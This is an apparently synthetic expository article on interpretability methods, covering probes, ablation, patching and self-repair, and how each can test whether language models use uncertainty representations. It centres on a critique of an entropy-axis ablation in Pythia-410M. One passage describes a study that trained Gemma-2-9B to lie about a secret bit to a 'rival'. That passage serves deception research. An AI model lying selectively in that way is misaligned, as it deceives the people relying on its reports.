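# Testing whether language models use their uncertainty representations: ablation, activation patching and training-time interventions

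## Uncertainty representations and the causal claims made about them

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. It computes those probabilities through many intermediate values, called activations. Some patterns in the activations vary with how uncertain the model is, or should be, and these patterns are called uncertainty representations. The model's behaviour may not depend on them. To test whether it does, researchers have to remove activations, add to them, move them between runs, or change what the model can represent while it trains.

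Researchers in this area often infer that a model does not use an uncertainty signal because removing the signal left its behaviour unchanged. *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) reports a roughly similar result from removing an "entropy axis" from Pythia-410M, a small open model, but draws a more guarded conclusion. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) reports clearer effects from intervening on the confidence that Google's Gemma 3 27B reports in words. The two studies altered different parts of different models and used "uncertainty" to mean different things.

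### A transformer's forward pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. In Pythia-410M that vector has 1,024 entries. It starts as an embedding, a learned vector for the token in question, and then passes through a stack of layers, 24 of them in Pythia-410M. Each layer adds its output to the vector. The running sum is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the step for layer ℓ like this, leaving out some rescaling operations:

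h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

The stream after any layer therefore equals the embedding plus everything the components up to that point have added. This lets an experimenter subtract one contribution and run the rest of the computation. A signal added at layer 5 is also still there at layer 20 unless a component in between cancels it.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately, while attention moves information between positions. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream at each position. It compares a position's query with the available keys to get attention weights, which sum to one and determine how much information comes from each position. The head then takes the weighted average of the value vectors, passes the result through a matrix and adds it to the residual stream. In the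 models discussed here, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

After the last layer, a matrix turns the residual stream at the last position into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

Researchers specify the site of an intervention by layer, token position and component. A small difference in site can greatly change the result. Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma's reported confidence by altering its activations at the line break right after an answer, but altering them at the next token did not change it.

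### Four quantities called uncertainty

Suppose a box holds two coins. Coin A lands heads 90% of the time, and coin B 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it once, gets heads, and asks a model which coin it is. The model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "B" and 0.4 to "A", answers "B", and writes "95%" when asked how confident it is.

Predictive entropy is the spread of the model's next-token probabilities:

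H = −Σ p log₂ p

For two outcomes with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the entropy is −(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4) ≈ 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for an even split. If a model put all its probability on one token, the entropy would be zero.

The exact Bayesian posterior depends only on the problem. Both coins were equally likely beforehand, so after one head the probability of coin A is 0.9, and the entropy of that posterior is about 0.47 bits. The model picked B, so the probability that its answer is correct is 0.1, but its stated confidence is 95%. The same question on the same run therefore gives 0.97 bits, 0.47 bits, 10% and 95%, and a researcher could call any of these the model's uncertainty.

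Entropy also doesn't depend on which option is most likely. If the model had put 0.9 on "B", its predictive entropy would have matched the Bayesian value exactly, but its answer would have been wrong nine times in ten. On ordinary text, predictive entropy also mixes uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. For example, a model may have no uncertainty about Australia's capital and still split its probability between starting its answer with "Canberra" and with "The".

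Measurements on real models show the same separation. Agarwal and colleagues built prompts containing up to eight labelled words ("happy is positive") for which they could calculate the Bayesian posterior, and compared its entropy with the model's predictive entropy. The average gap ranged from 0.23 bits in Qwen2.5-7B to 0.59 bits in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Models can also be confidently wrong, and *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) gives the example of TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Stated confidence also has its own sources. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that activations just before the answer in Gemma 3 27B predicted both stated confidence and a separate calibrated confidence score, each well beyond what the other could account for. The same activations were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones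 (AUROC 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) finds that the representation tied to stated confidence strongly predicts whether a model will commit to an answer or abstain, and is nearly at right angles to the representation of correctness.

The results of an experiment on one of the four therefore do not automatically apply to the others. If removing an entropy direction does not change stated confidence, the most likely reason may be that the two were never closely related.

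### What a probe shows

Researchers usually find an uncertainty representation by training a probe, a small model that predicts some quantity y from activations. A linear probe computes ŷ = w·h + b, where h is the activation and researchers fit w and b on examples with known values of y. If the probe predicts y accurately on new examples, y is decodable from those activations.

A probe can score well even if the model doesn't use the information the probe finds. The probe may detect something that merely correlates with the target. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that succeeds because the activations encode which word is present. An entropy probe could similarly succeed by detecting rare words or a particular prompt format. A flexible enough probe may also construct the answer itself. To check for this, Barez and colleagues recommend a control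 task, in which researchers assign labels at random and measure how well the probe learns them. The probe's selectivity is the gap between its performance on real and random labels. Even if researchers rule out both problems, the signal may be left over from earlier processing, with no later component taking it as input.

Low probe accuracy is also hard to interpret. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, notes that people tend to take it as a sign that the property is absent. The property may be present in a form that the probe cannot express.

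Decodability and causal effect can diverge in either direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could decode the count from the object tokens, but replacing those tokens' activations did not affect the prediction. In the middle layers, the same replacement flipped predictions even though probes recovered little about the count.

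Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny two-layer models to close nested brackets, a task where the true value of every relevant variable is known. Their probe recovered nesting depth fairly well (a correlation of 0.67), yet removing the depth directions from the residual stream did not reduce accuracy in the harder variants of the model. Blocking the one attention link from a closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 0.97, compared with 0.01 for a random link. Interventions on queries and keys showed that the depth and distance directions do help compute where attention goes, so the model probably uses depth by another route, despite the null result from removing it.

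What counts as use also depends on which output is examined. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example in which the correct label Z is 0 or 1 and the model's logits for classes zero and one are 0 and Z − 2. The second logit is always −2 or −1, so it reveals the label perfectly, but the model still chooses class zero every time. The model therefore makes no use of Z in its choices, but it does in its probabilities, since class one gets about 0.12 when Z is 0 and about 0.27 when Z is 1.

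### The interventions

In the formulas below, h is the activation at the chosen site, h′ is its replacement, and u is a unit vector.

| Intervention | Formula | What the researcher does |
|---|---|---|
| Directional ablation | h′ = h − (h·u)u | Removes the component of h along u and leaves the rest |
| Multi-layer ablation | h′ = h − (h·u)u at each chosen layer | Removes a direction at several layers in the same forward pass |
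| Multi-axis ablation | h′ = h − UUᵀh | Removes a whole subspace, where the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length one |
| Mean ablation | h′ = average of h over many inputs | Replaces the activation with its typical value |
| Activation patching | h′ = h from a run on another input | Moves an activation between runs |
| Steering | h′ = h + αu | Adds a multiple α of a direction |
| Training-time intervention | for example, loss′ = loss + λ × penalty on the signal | Changes the loss, gradients, activations or architecture while the model is still learning its weights |

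Directional ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. For example, if the activation is h = (2, 1) and the direction is u = (0.6, 0.8), then h·u = 2, so the researcher subtracts 2u = (1.2, 1.6) and gets h′ = (0.8, −0.6). The component along u is now zero, as it would be for any other input. However, a later part of the model that reads from a direction close to u, but not identical to it, still receives a nonzero input.

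Patching comes in two forms. In denoising, the researcher puts an intact activation into a run whose input has been corrupted and checks whether the behaviour returns. In noising, the researcher puts a corrupted activation into an intact run. Each of these interventions needs a matched control of the same size and in the same place, but without the signal of interest, because almost any disturbance to a network can change its output a little.

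### Five claims and how each could fail

The loose statement that a model "uses" an uncertainty representation can stand for at least five claims.

The weakest claim is that the signal is *decodable*. This claim fails if a probe of the agreed kind, trained on enough examples, predicts new cases no better than it would if trained on shuffled labels. Strictly, that result is evidence only against decodability by that kind of probe.

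A stronger claim is that the signal *changes the output when altered*. Steering and patching are the natural tests. The claim is refuted if moving the signal across its normal range of values shifts the output no more than the matched control does. A positive result shows that intervening on the direction can change the model's behaviour, but not that the model ordinarily relies on it.

The signal is *necessary* if the behaviour fails without it. One clean counterexample is enough to refute this: the signal is verifiably gone from the site and the behaviour is intact. Since most real results lie somewhere in between, Barez and colleagues define a score,

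necessity = 1 − (performance after ablation ÷ original performance)

If accuracy falls from 90% to 81%, the score is 0.10. The ratio understates the loss on tasks where guessing does well. On a two-way choice, a model that drops from 90% to 50% scores only 0.44, even though it now does no better than guessing.

Unchanged behaviour after a signal is removed can show that the signal is unnecessary, but not that the model doesn't use it. If two sites hold the same information and the later computation can work from either, neither is necessary, though both may be contributing on every run. Barez and colleagues likewise caution that unchanged performance after removing what a probe has found does not show that the information is unused.

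A signal is *sufficient* if restoring or inserting it alone, in a run that otherwise lacks it, produces the behaviour. Neither sufficiency nor necessity implies the other. Either of two duplicate signals may be sufficient while neither is necessary, and a signal that works only in combination with another may be necessary without being sufficient. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit, a set of connected components that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour, typically explains 60–80% of the variation in that behaviour. They also say that sparse circuits that are both necessary and sufficient are rare.

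The most demanding claim is that the signal *carries the effect of the evidence on behaviour*. In the coin example, more tosses should change the signal, and that change should then alter the answer or the confidence. If the signal does not change when the evidence does, the claim is false. If it does change, a researcher needs two runs to test the claim, one with little evidence and one with more. Inserting the signal from the second run into the first should move behaviour towards that of the second, and holding the signal at its first-run value during the second run should block part of the shift. If neither happens, the site does not carry the effect on its own, but it could still belong to a group of sites that does. For example, if the model holds three copies of the signal and follows the majority, changing any one copy would not affect behaviour in either test.

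Steering alone cannot establish this last claim, because a direction that reliably raises stated confidence when a researcher adds it may never vary with the evidence on natural inputs.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

These claims roughly fit the three levels of causal questions that the computer scientist Judea Pearl describes in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). Association concerns what one can learn by observing, intervention concerns what happens if one changes something, and counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Answers at a lower level do not in general settle questions at a higher one.

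*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the scheme to language models. Its running example is refusal, but the same reasoning carries over directly to stated confidence. A probe that predicts stated confidence y from an activation h gives an association, p(y | h) ≠ p(y). Ablation, patching and steering give interventional evidence, a comparison of p(y) with p(y | do(h := h′)), where "do" marks a value that the researcher has imposed. A counterfactual question concerns a single run, such as whether a model that wrote "95%" on a prompt would have written "60%" if h had been different.

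In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence supports. Much of the problem comes from ambiguous verbs such as "encodes", which can mean that a probe can predict a variable from the model's activations or that the model uses the variable in its computation.

They also class necessity as counterfactual, because it concerns what would have happened on a specific input without the component. They argue that patching cannot answer this, since a proper counterfactual requires inferring the hidden factors behind the observed run and holding them fixed while changing one thing. This seems stricter than it needs to be for a transformer, because the computation from prompt to logits has no hidden factors. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and read off the resulting logits. Chance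 enters when the model samples its words, and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) handles that step by treating the model as a system of structural equations. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) argues that the three levels give distributions of the same form in language models if one conditions only on the input, though their meanings still differ.

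The warning matters more when the variable is "the model's uncertainty" rather than a list of numbers. Rerunning a prompt with h changed shows what the logits would have been, but it cannot show that the edit changed the model's uncertainty and nothing else, because that variable is a researcher's interpretation of the activations. Barez and colleagues treat necessity as something to test by ablation and average over many prompts, which is the more practical definition for these experiments.

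A null result from ablation means that p(y | do(h := h′)) is close to p(y) for the prompts tested and the output measured. Concluding that the model does not use the uncertainty signal requires assuming that the ablation removed all of it, that no other site held a copy, that later components did not compensate, that the measured behaviour depends on uncertainty, and that the experiment was precise enough to detect a modest effect.

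## What cutting one direction at one layer shows

Agarwal and colleagues gave Pythia-410M short prompts that labelled words "positive" or "negative". At a single layer, they removed a direction whose coordinate correlated with the model's predictive entropy, then checked whether that entropy still followed the evidence in the prompt as closely as before. It mostly did, as it did when they removed a random direction instead. How much this null result means depends on what the task requires and exactly what they removed.

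### The word-labelling task

The task is called SULA, for Synthetic Unary Likelihood Augmentation. Each prompt lists k examples of the form "happy is positive" and then gives a new word. There are 250 prompts for each value of k (0, 1, 2, 4 and 8). The words come from a list of 50 positive and 50 negative words, and the labels match the words' real sentiment 70% of the time.

To have something to compare the model with, they worked out how uncertain an ideal reasoner would be. They assumed an unknown number θ, the probability that a word is positive, and treated every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. This is the Beta(1,1) prior of a Beta-Bernoulli model, the standard way to learn the bias of a coin from tosses. Labels are noisy in their model, with a 10% chance of being wrong:

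p("positive" | θ) = 0.9θ + 0.1(1 − θ) = 0.1 + 0.8θ

p("negative" | θ) = 0.1θ + 0.9(1 − θ) = 0.9 − 0.8θ

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by one of these factors for each example and rescales the result. After a single "positive", the average value of θ moves from 0.5 to about 0.63, and the probability that the next label is "positive" rises from 0.5 to about 0.61. Eight "positive" labels in a row raise it to 0.81.

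Agarwal and colleagues then compared the entropy of this posterior with the model's predictive entropy, using the average absolute difference in bits and the correlation. They call both measures calibration. Without any intervention, Pythia's predictive entropy fell as the number of examples grew, as it should.

### The axis and the three interventions

To find the entropy axis, the researchers ran 200 prompts and collected the value vectors of the final token at each layer. They standardized these vectors and computed the first principal component, which is the direction along which the standardized vectors vary most. They chose its sign so that a higher coordinate went with higher predictive entropy. They tested the interventions on 300 other prompts.

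This procedure uses entropy only to choose the direction's sign. The direction itself is the first principal component, which captures the most variation regardless of its cause, and in Pythia it happens to correlate with entropy. A probe trained to predict entropy might well have found a different direction with a stronger correlation.

The researchers ran the single-layer experiments at layers 12 and 23. Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 23 is the last one. At each layer they tried three interventions on the value vector v, both along the entropy axis u and along a random axis. In the table, σ is the standard deviation of v·u across prompts.

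| Intervention | New value vector | Result along the entropy axis | Result along a random axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axis-cut | v − (v·u)u | Axis–entropy correlation falls from about 0.27–0.32 to near zero | Correlation changes by about 0.01 |
| Axis-only | (v·u)u | Correlation stays the same or rises slightly | Correlation almost disappears |
| Axis-shift | v + σu or v − σu | Small changes in calibration that depend on the direction of the shift | Almost no change |

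Calibration changed only modestly under the cuts. Removing the entropy axis did not consistently hurt it more than removing a random axis did.

### Why the correlation had to fall

The cut sets v·u to zero on every prompt, so the fall in its correlation with entropy follows from the cut and is not evidence about the model. The correlation between a constant and entropy is undefined, so the small correlations that remained, some slightly negative, probably come from rounding error or from measuring a slightly different coordinate than the one removed.

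The results for random axes are just as predictable, because a random axis r is nearly perpendicular to u in a space with this many dimensions. Removing the component along r therefore leaves v·u almost unchanged, while keeping only that component removes nearly all of v·u. Any remaining change in the correlation must come mainly from the intervention's effect on the model's predictive entropy.

These numbers are still useful because they confirm that the code edited the intended direction. But they would be the same whether the model never used the entropy axis or relied on it completely, so only the calibration results are evidence about behaviour.

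### From "no change" to "not used"

Concluding from unchanged calibration that Pythia does not use this uncertainty representation requires the same five premises as any null result from ablation. The cut must remove the signal fully, the model must have no other copy of it, later layers must not compensate for the loss, the behaviour tested must depend on uncertainty, and the measurement must be precise enough to detect a change. The model must also do the task well enough for damage to show, and the comparison with the random cut must be fair.

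Agarwal and colleagues do not draw that conclusion, but their experiment is a good test of the premises because they give enough detail to check each one.

### Did the cut remove the information?

The coordinate that the researchers removed carried little information about Pythia's predictive entropy, at least as measured by a simple correlation. The correlation was 0.27 to 0.32, so the coordinate accounted for only about 7% to 10% of the variation in entropy.

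Other directions in the same value vectors may have carried more information about entropy. On prompts from mixed subjects, the first principal component of Pythia's last-layer values accounted for about 80% of their variance, and the second for nearly all the rest. The cut leaves the second component intact, so if that component also varies with entropy on the SULA prompts, later computation could still get the information from it.

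An easy way to check this is to train a new probe on the activations after the cut. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, did so with small sequence models he had trained on formal tasks. One task was to track how deeply brackets are nested, and another was to track parity, or whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In a transformer on the bracket task, the original probe read the depth perfectly, and a new probe still read it perfectly after the cut. In Mamba, another type of model, a new probe on the parity task scored 0.988 after the cut, compared with 0.987 before. Jiang repeated the check across 60 combinations of task, model and random seed, and in 58 of them accuracy after one cut stayed within 0.02 of its starting value.

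A simple example illustrates his explanation. Suppose an activation holds the same binary variable y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing the direction the probe reads gives h′ = (0, y). The old probe now fails completely, but a new one can read y from the second copy. If the model also uses the second copy, its behaviour will not change.

The falling correlation in Pythia shows that the old probe failed. To support the claim that the information was gone, the researchers would have to show that a newly trained probe also could not recover predictive entropy from the edited values.

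Standardizing the activations creates another problem, because a direction found in standardized coordinates has to be converted before it is removed from the raw activations. Jiang shows that converting a probe's direction gives extra weight to coordinates that hardly vary. In a pretrained Mamba model fine-tuned on parity, the converted direction carried no more variance than a random one. Removing it lowered accuracy by 0.02%, which is weak evidence about what the model uses. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated their axis on standardized values, but their formula for the cut applies it directly to the value vector. Their axis is a principal component, which behaves differently from a probe here, so the same failure need not occur. But the direction that varies most in standardized values may not be the one that varies most in the raw values.

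It is also unclear whether the axis represents uncertainty. On SULA prompts, uncertainty tends to fall as evidence grows, so a direction that tracks the amount of evidence will look like an entropy axis. In a related analysis of the last layer, the position of Pythia's value vectors along the first principal component correlated with the number of examples at 0.86, far above the correlation with predictive entropy in the intervention experiments. The axis can't be a simple counter, because its coordinate hardly moved when the researchers shuffled the labels among the words. It could still track something like the amount of consistent evidence.

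*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that this kind of ambiguity can be badly misleading. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, to report a secret bit truthfully to an "ally" and falsely to a "rival". On ally prompts the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained there could be detecting either. When tested for truth on rival prompts, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006, meaning it ranked almost every case the wrong way round. A probe trained on both kinds of prompt scored 1.000 on the same activations. Separating uncertainty from evidence in the same way would require some prompts whose many examples leave the answer uncertain and others whose few examples settle it.

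### Routes around the cut

Even a cut that removed everything from the value vector would have left the model with several other sources. An attention head's output at the final position T is a weighted average of value vectors,

output = Σ aⱼvⱼ

where aⱼ is the attention that the head gives to position j. In the detailed formula for the cut, the value vectors carry the index T, so the researchers appear to have edited only those of the final token. A more general formula elsewhere in the paper has no position index, which leaves some doubt.

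If the edit did apply only to the final token, the intervention was very small. A head's attention-weighted average of value vectors would change by a_T(v·u)u, where a_T is the head's attention to the final token and u is limited to the part that belongs to that head. A head that gives the final token 5% of its attention would pass on only 5% of the edit. The labels in the examples sit at earlier positions, and their value vectors would have reached the final position unchanged, including any component along u. The edit could not have affected any other position at that layer, because tokens in Pythia cannot attend to later ones.

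A larger gap, whichever positions the researchers edited, is that editing the value vectors does not remove information about uncertainty from the residual stream. A head computes its values from the stream, so any such information in them must already be in the stream at that position. The same layer's MLP and every later layer can still take it as input.

Pythia's design makes this gap somewhat wider. In many transformers, the attention part of a layer adds its output to the stream before the MLP runs. In Pythia, the two run in parallel (*Pythia*, 2023), so both take the same stream as input. The MLP at layer 12 or 23 therefore gets exactly the input it would have had without the cut.

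At layer 23, the stream contains everything the previous 23 layers have added. The cut changes only part of the last addition, so if the model combines the labels mainly in earlier layers, the result still reaches the output. Of the five premises, this one seems to fail most clearly.

### Could later layers compensate?

After layer 12, eleven more layers run before the model produces its logits. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a study of how language models respond in different modes, gives this as a reason not to cut at only one layer, because later layers can write the removed component back. They could do so from the copy in the residual stream, without any special mechanism for repairing damage. Later components can also change their output in a way that compensates for a missing one, which is called self-repair.

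Layer 23 is the last layer, and its attention and MLP run in parallel, so only the final normalization and the matrix that produces the logits come after the edited attention output. The normalization can rescale what it receives, but it cannot rebuild the removed component from other information.

The two null results therefore need partly different explanations. Compensation may have hidden an effect at layer 12, but it can hardly explain the result at layer 23, where the untouched stream is a much more likely explanation. This difference made it useful to test both layers, but the two results do not add up to one strong null, because an effect could have been hidden in a different way at each layer.

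### Would damage have been visible?

Pythia was not good at the task, so cutting the direction could reduce its accuracy only slightly. In the main experiments with these prompts, which covered Pythia and two other models, Agarwal and colleagues found an average gap of 0.31 to 0.44 bits between predictive entropy and the Bayesian value.

Under the likelihoods above, both labels are equally likely when the prompt has no examples, so the next label has an entropy of 1 bit. After eight identical labels, the probability that the next label matches them is 0.81, and the entropy is still about 0.70 bits. Because the entropy varies by only 0.30 bits, a model that gave 0.85 bits on every prompt would never be off by more than 0.15 bits.

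That comparison is rough, because Agarwal and colleagues describe their reference value as the entropy of the posterior over θ, not the predictive entropy. After four "positive" and four "negative" labels, θ is likely to be close to 0.5, so the posterior is narrower than it was at the start, but the next label is still equally likely to be positive or negative. A model could therefore handle the evidence perfectly and keep its predictive entropy at 1 bit while the posterior's entropy fell, and the calibration measure would penalize it.

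The reference model also doesn't use which word has which label. Its likelihood depends only on θ, so shuffling the labels among the words in a prompt leaves the posterior unchanged. The researchers used this kind of shuffling as a control because they thought it destroys the evidence, and it largely eliminated the usual fall in predictive entropy. This suggests that the models were using whether the labels fit the words' meanings, which is reasonable, since the labels fit 70% of the time. The Bayesian value is therefore a poor standard for what the models were doing. Cutting a direction could damage their use of word meanings without moving them further from that value.

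The average error can also hide a signal's effect. Suppose that without a certain signal, a model's entropy would be 0.40 bits too high on every prompt, and that the signal raises it by 0.05 bits on half the prompts and lowers it by 0.05 on the other half. The errors are then 0.45 and 0.35 bits, which average 0.40. Removing the signal makes every error 0.40, so the average does not change, even though the signal was affecting the output on every prompt. The correlation with the Bayesian entropy could detect such a change, so it is probably the better measure for this experiment.

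A model may not need an uncertainty representation for this task. It could add up the evidence for "positive" and "negative" and turn the totals into logits. If the two logits are equal, the softmax gives 1 bit of entropy over the two labels, and if they differ by 1.45, it gives about 0.70 bits. The output becomes less uncertain as the evidence favors one label more strongly, but no component needs to take uncertainty as an input. An entropy axis in such a model could be a by-product of the calculation, and removing it would have no effect even in a perfect experiment.

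### Is the comparison fair and precise?

Cutting a random axis tests whether any cut at this site would disturb the model. The control is imperfect because the first principal component is the direction with the most variance, and cutting a random axis will usually remove much less of it. That difference should make the entropy cut look more harmful, so it does not explain why the cut had so little effect.

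Researchers can build more closely matched controls. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of an image model, compares removing a block's output with disturbances of the same size at the same position. These disturbances differ from the ablation only in being unrelated to what the block computed.

A null result also requires evidence that the intervention changed the output. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, removing a random direction left the rate of the behaviour under study almost unchanged, at 19 and 23 out of 50 in two test sets, compared with 21 and 23 without any intervention. Yet it changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 responses, so the stable rate is evidence about the behaviour. For Pythia, the equivalent check would be to measure how much removing each direction changed the next-token probabilities. If removing the entropy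 direction hardly changed them, unchanged calibration would mean only that the intervention was too weak.

Cutting the entropy direction was probably a weak edit, so any real effect might be very small. The cut removed a coordinate that accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in predictive entropy, perhaps at only one token, and left the residual stream alone. With 300 prompts, a correlation near 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.05. Comparing two interventions on the same prompts can be more precise, but ruling out a small effect would still require a confidence interval for the difference between the entropy cut and the random cuts, not just the finding that the entropy cut was not consistently worse.

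### What a positive result would show

If cutting the entropy axis at layer 12 had ruined Pythia's calibration, while equally large random cuts had not, the result would have shown that the model's performance depended on that direction at that layer. Most of the objections above would also have been much weaker, because any backup route or later repair would have failed to prevent the damage.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports a small example of such a result in a 160-million-parameter language model, at a stage of training when it did worse than chance on a two-way choice. The researchers found a direction that separates repeated names from names that appear for the first time, and tested whether it was causing the errors by subtracting increasing amounts of it at one token. Accuracy fell from 0.317 to 0.297, 0.290, 0.270 and finally 0.230, and control directions did not have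 the same effect. The effect grew with the amount subtracted, which makes an accident less likely. The fall also ruled out the explanation the researchers were testing, because accuracy should have risen if the direction had been causing the errors.

When cutting a direction harms a model's performance, the cause might be the loss of other information that the direction carries along with uncertainty, particularly if researchers chose the direction for its variance. Jiang found that cutting one direction in the bracket task reduced the transformer's accuracy by close to a third, although a new probe could still read the nesting depth perfectly. The model depended on having the information in one particular form. Since the information was still available, the experiment could not show whether the model could do the task without it.

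Removing whole components tends to have larger effects, but is weaker evidence of what they represent. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, removed layers one at a time from a small transformer that matched the exact Bayesian entropy to within 0.003 bits, and each removal raised the error more than tenfold. Every layer in that model was necessary, but a layer does many things besides represent entropy, so the result does not show that the model uses an uncertainty signal.

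### A readout or a bottleneck?

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the entropy axis in Pythia is a "privileged readout" of uncertainty rather than a single bottleneck for Bayesian updating. Evidence must pass through a bottleneck to affect the answer, whereas a readout is a place where researchers can measure a quantity while the model computes the answer elsewhere. A car's fuel gauge is a readout, since disconnecting it does not change how far the car can go.

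The claim that the axis is not a bottleneck is well supported for the two sites tested, layers 12 and 23. If all the evidence had to pass through that one direction at either layer, removing it should have stopped the model's predictive entropy from changing with the evidence, and even a rough calibration measure would probably have shown this. The architecture also makes such a bottleneck unlikely, because the residual stream bypasses every attention head.

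The case for calling the axis a readout is less secure. The researchers offer two explanations for the null result. Information about uncertainty may be spread over many dimensions and layers, or the axis may reflect a computation that takes place elsewhere. The axis contributes causally, along with other parts of the model, only under the first explanation, but a single cut would be expected to change little under either. The researchers say that choosing between stronger causal accounts would take further kinds of experiment, including cuts at several layers and activation patching.

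In the axis-shift experiment, moving the activation one standard deviation along the axis towards higher entropy slightly improved the correlation with the Bayesian value, while random shifts did almost nothing. If the axis were a pure readout, the shift should not have affected calibration, so the result is weak evidence that the direction has some influence on the output. It does not show that the model gets information about uncertainty from the direction, because the researchers added the same amount on every prompt, and a constant carries no information about which prompts are uncertain. The shift may simply have moved the output probabilities into a range where existing differences between prompts had more effect on entropy.

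A pure readout would also be odd at layer 23. The last attention heads write to the residual stream, which feeds almost directly into the logits, so changing the final token's value vector will alter the label probabilities unless the output matrices discard the change or it raises both labels' logits equally. A pure readout is more plausible at layer 12, since the later layers may never take input from that direction.

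## How redundancy and compensation hide a component's role

Suppose a model abstains from answering whenever an uncertainty signal in its residual stream exceeds 1, and two layers each add 2 to that signal. The total is 4, so the model abstains. Removing either layer's contribution leaves 2, and the model still abstains, so testing the layers one at a time would suggest that neither plays a role. Removing both contributions brings the total to 0, and the model answers.

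In this example, the second layer wrote 2 both before and after the cut. The decision stayed the same only because 2 is still above the threshold. This is standing redundancy, in which both copies are always active. A backup, by contrast, writes nothing while the first layer is intact and starts writing when the first layer's signal is gone. A third possibility is a counterweight, which normally pushes the total down and pushes less once that signal disappears.

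In each row below, the first layer writes 2 and the researcher removes it.

| Second layer | Writes before the cut | Writes after the cut | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing copy | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Backup | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Counterweight | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With a standing copy, the total falls by the full 2, so a graded measure would show the loss even though the yes-or-no decision does not. With a backup, the total does not change, and with a counterweight it falls by half of what the first layer wrote. The calibration measure in the Pythia-410M experiment is graded, so a standing copy that simply added to the entropy axis would not have hidden the loss completely unless a later step was saturated.

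Redundancy can hide much of a component's role when only that component is removed. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) found that in small transformers that sort sequences, removing certain components one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, but removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. Across ten training runs, the joint loss ranged from 10 points to all of the model's accuracy. We can't determine from accuracy alone whether the remaining components changed what they were doing.

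### The Hydra effect and self-repair

Researchers detect such a change by comparing two measures of a component's importance. Its direct effect is what its output adds to a token's logit when everything else stays fixed. Its total effect is how much the logit changes when researchers remove the component and let the later layers run without it. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing the component also removes input to later layers.

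McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the opposite in most layers of a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. In one example, after they ablated the attention at layer 18, the attention at layer 20 contributed much more to the model's preferred token. They named this compensation by later layers the Hydra effect.

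Part of the response came from late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the preferred token and lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The response was closest to linear at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit on the removed layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of its variation. Almost all of the compensation there came from the MLPs lowering the logit less, and very little from other attention layers taking over.

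Other researchers had suspected that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, teaches models to compensate. Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still compensates, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

A component can also have no total effect because later components always cancel what it writes. If a later layer writes −x whenever an earlier layer writes x, ablating the earlier layer doesn't change the model's output. No other component has taken over the earlier layer's role, because its signal never reached the output. Ablation gives the same null result when another component does take over.

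Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was rarely complete and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens, the logit rose after the ablation. In Pythia-410M, the model with the entropy axis, one head had a substantial direct effect that was not clearly related to the change in the logit. Averaging over many prompts can hide this variation.

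### How normalization restores part of a lost signal

Some of the repair comes from the final normalization step, not from a response by any attention head or MLP. Just before a transformer computes its logits, LayerNorm (or a close variant, RMSNorm, in some models) divides the residual stream by a factor S, which is proportional to the stream's length. Components often write in similar directions, so removing one tends to shorten the stream. The model then divides by a smaller factor, S′, which makes whatever is left in the stream larger.

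If nothing else responds, Rushing and Nanda show that the logit changes by

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

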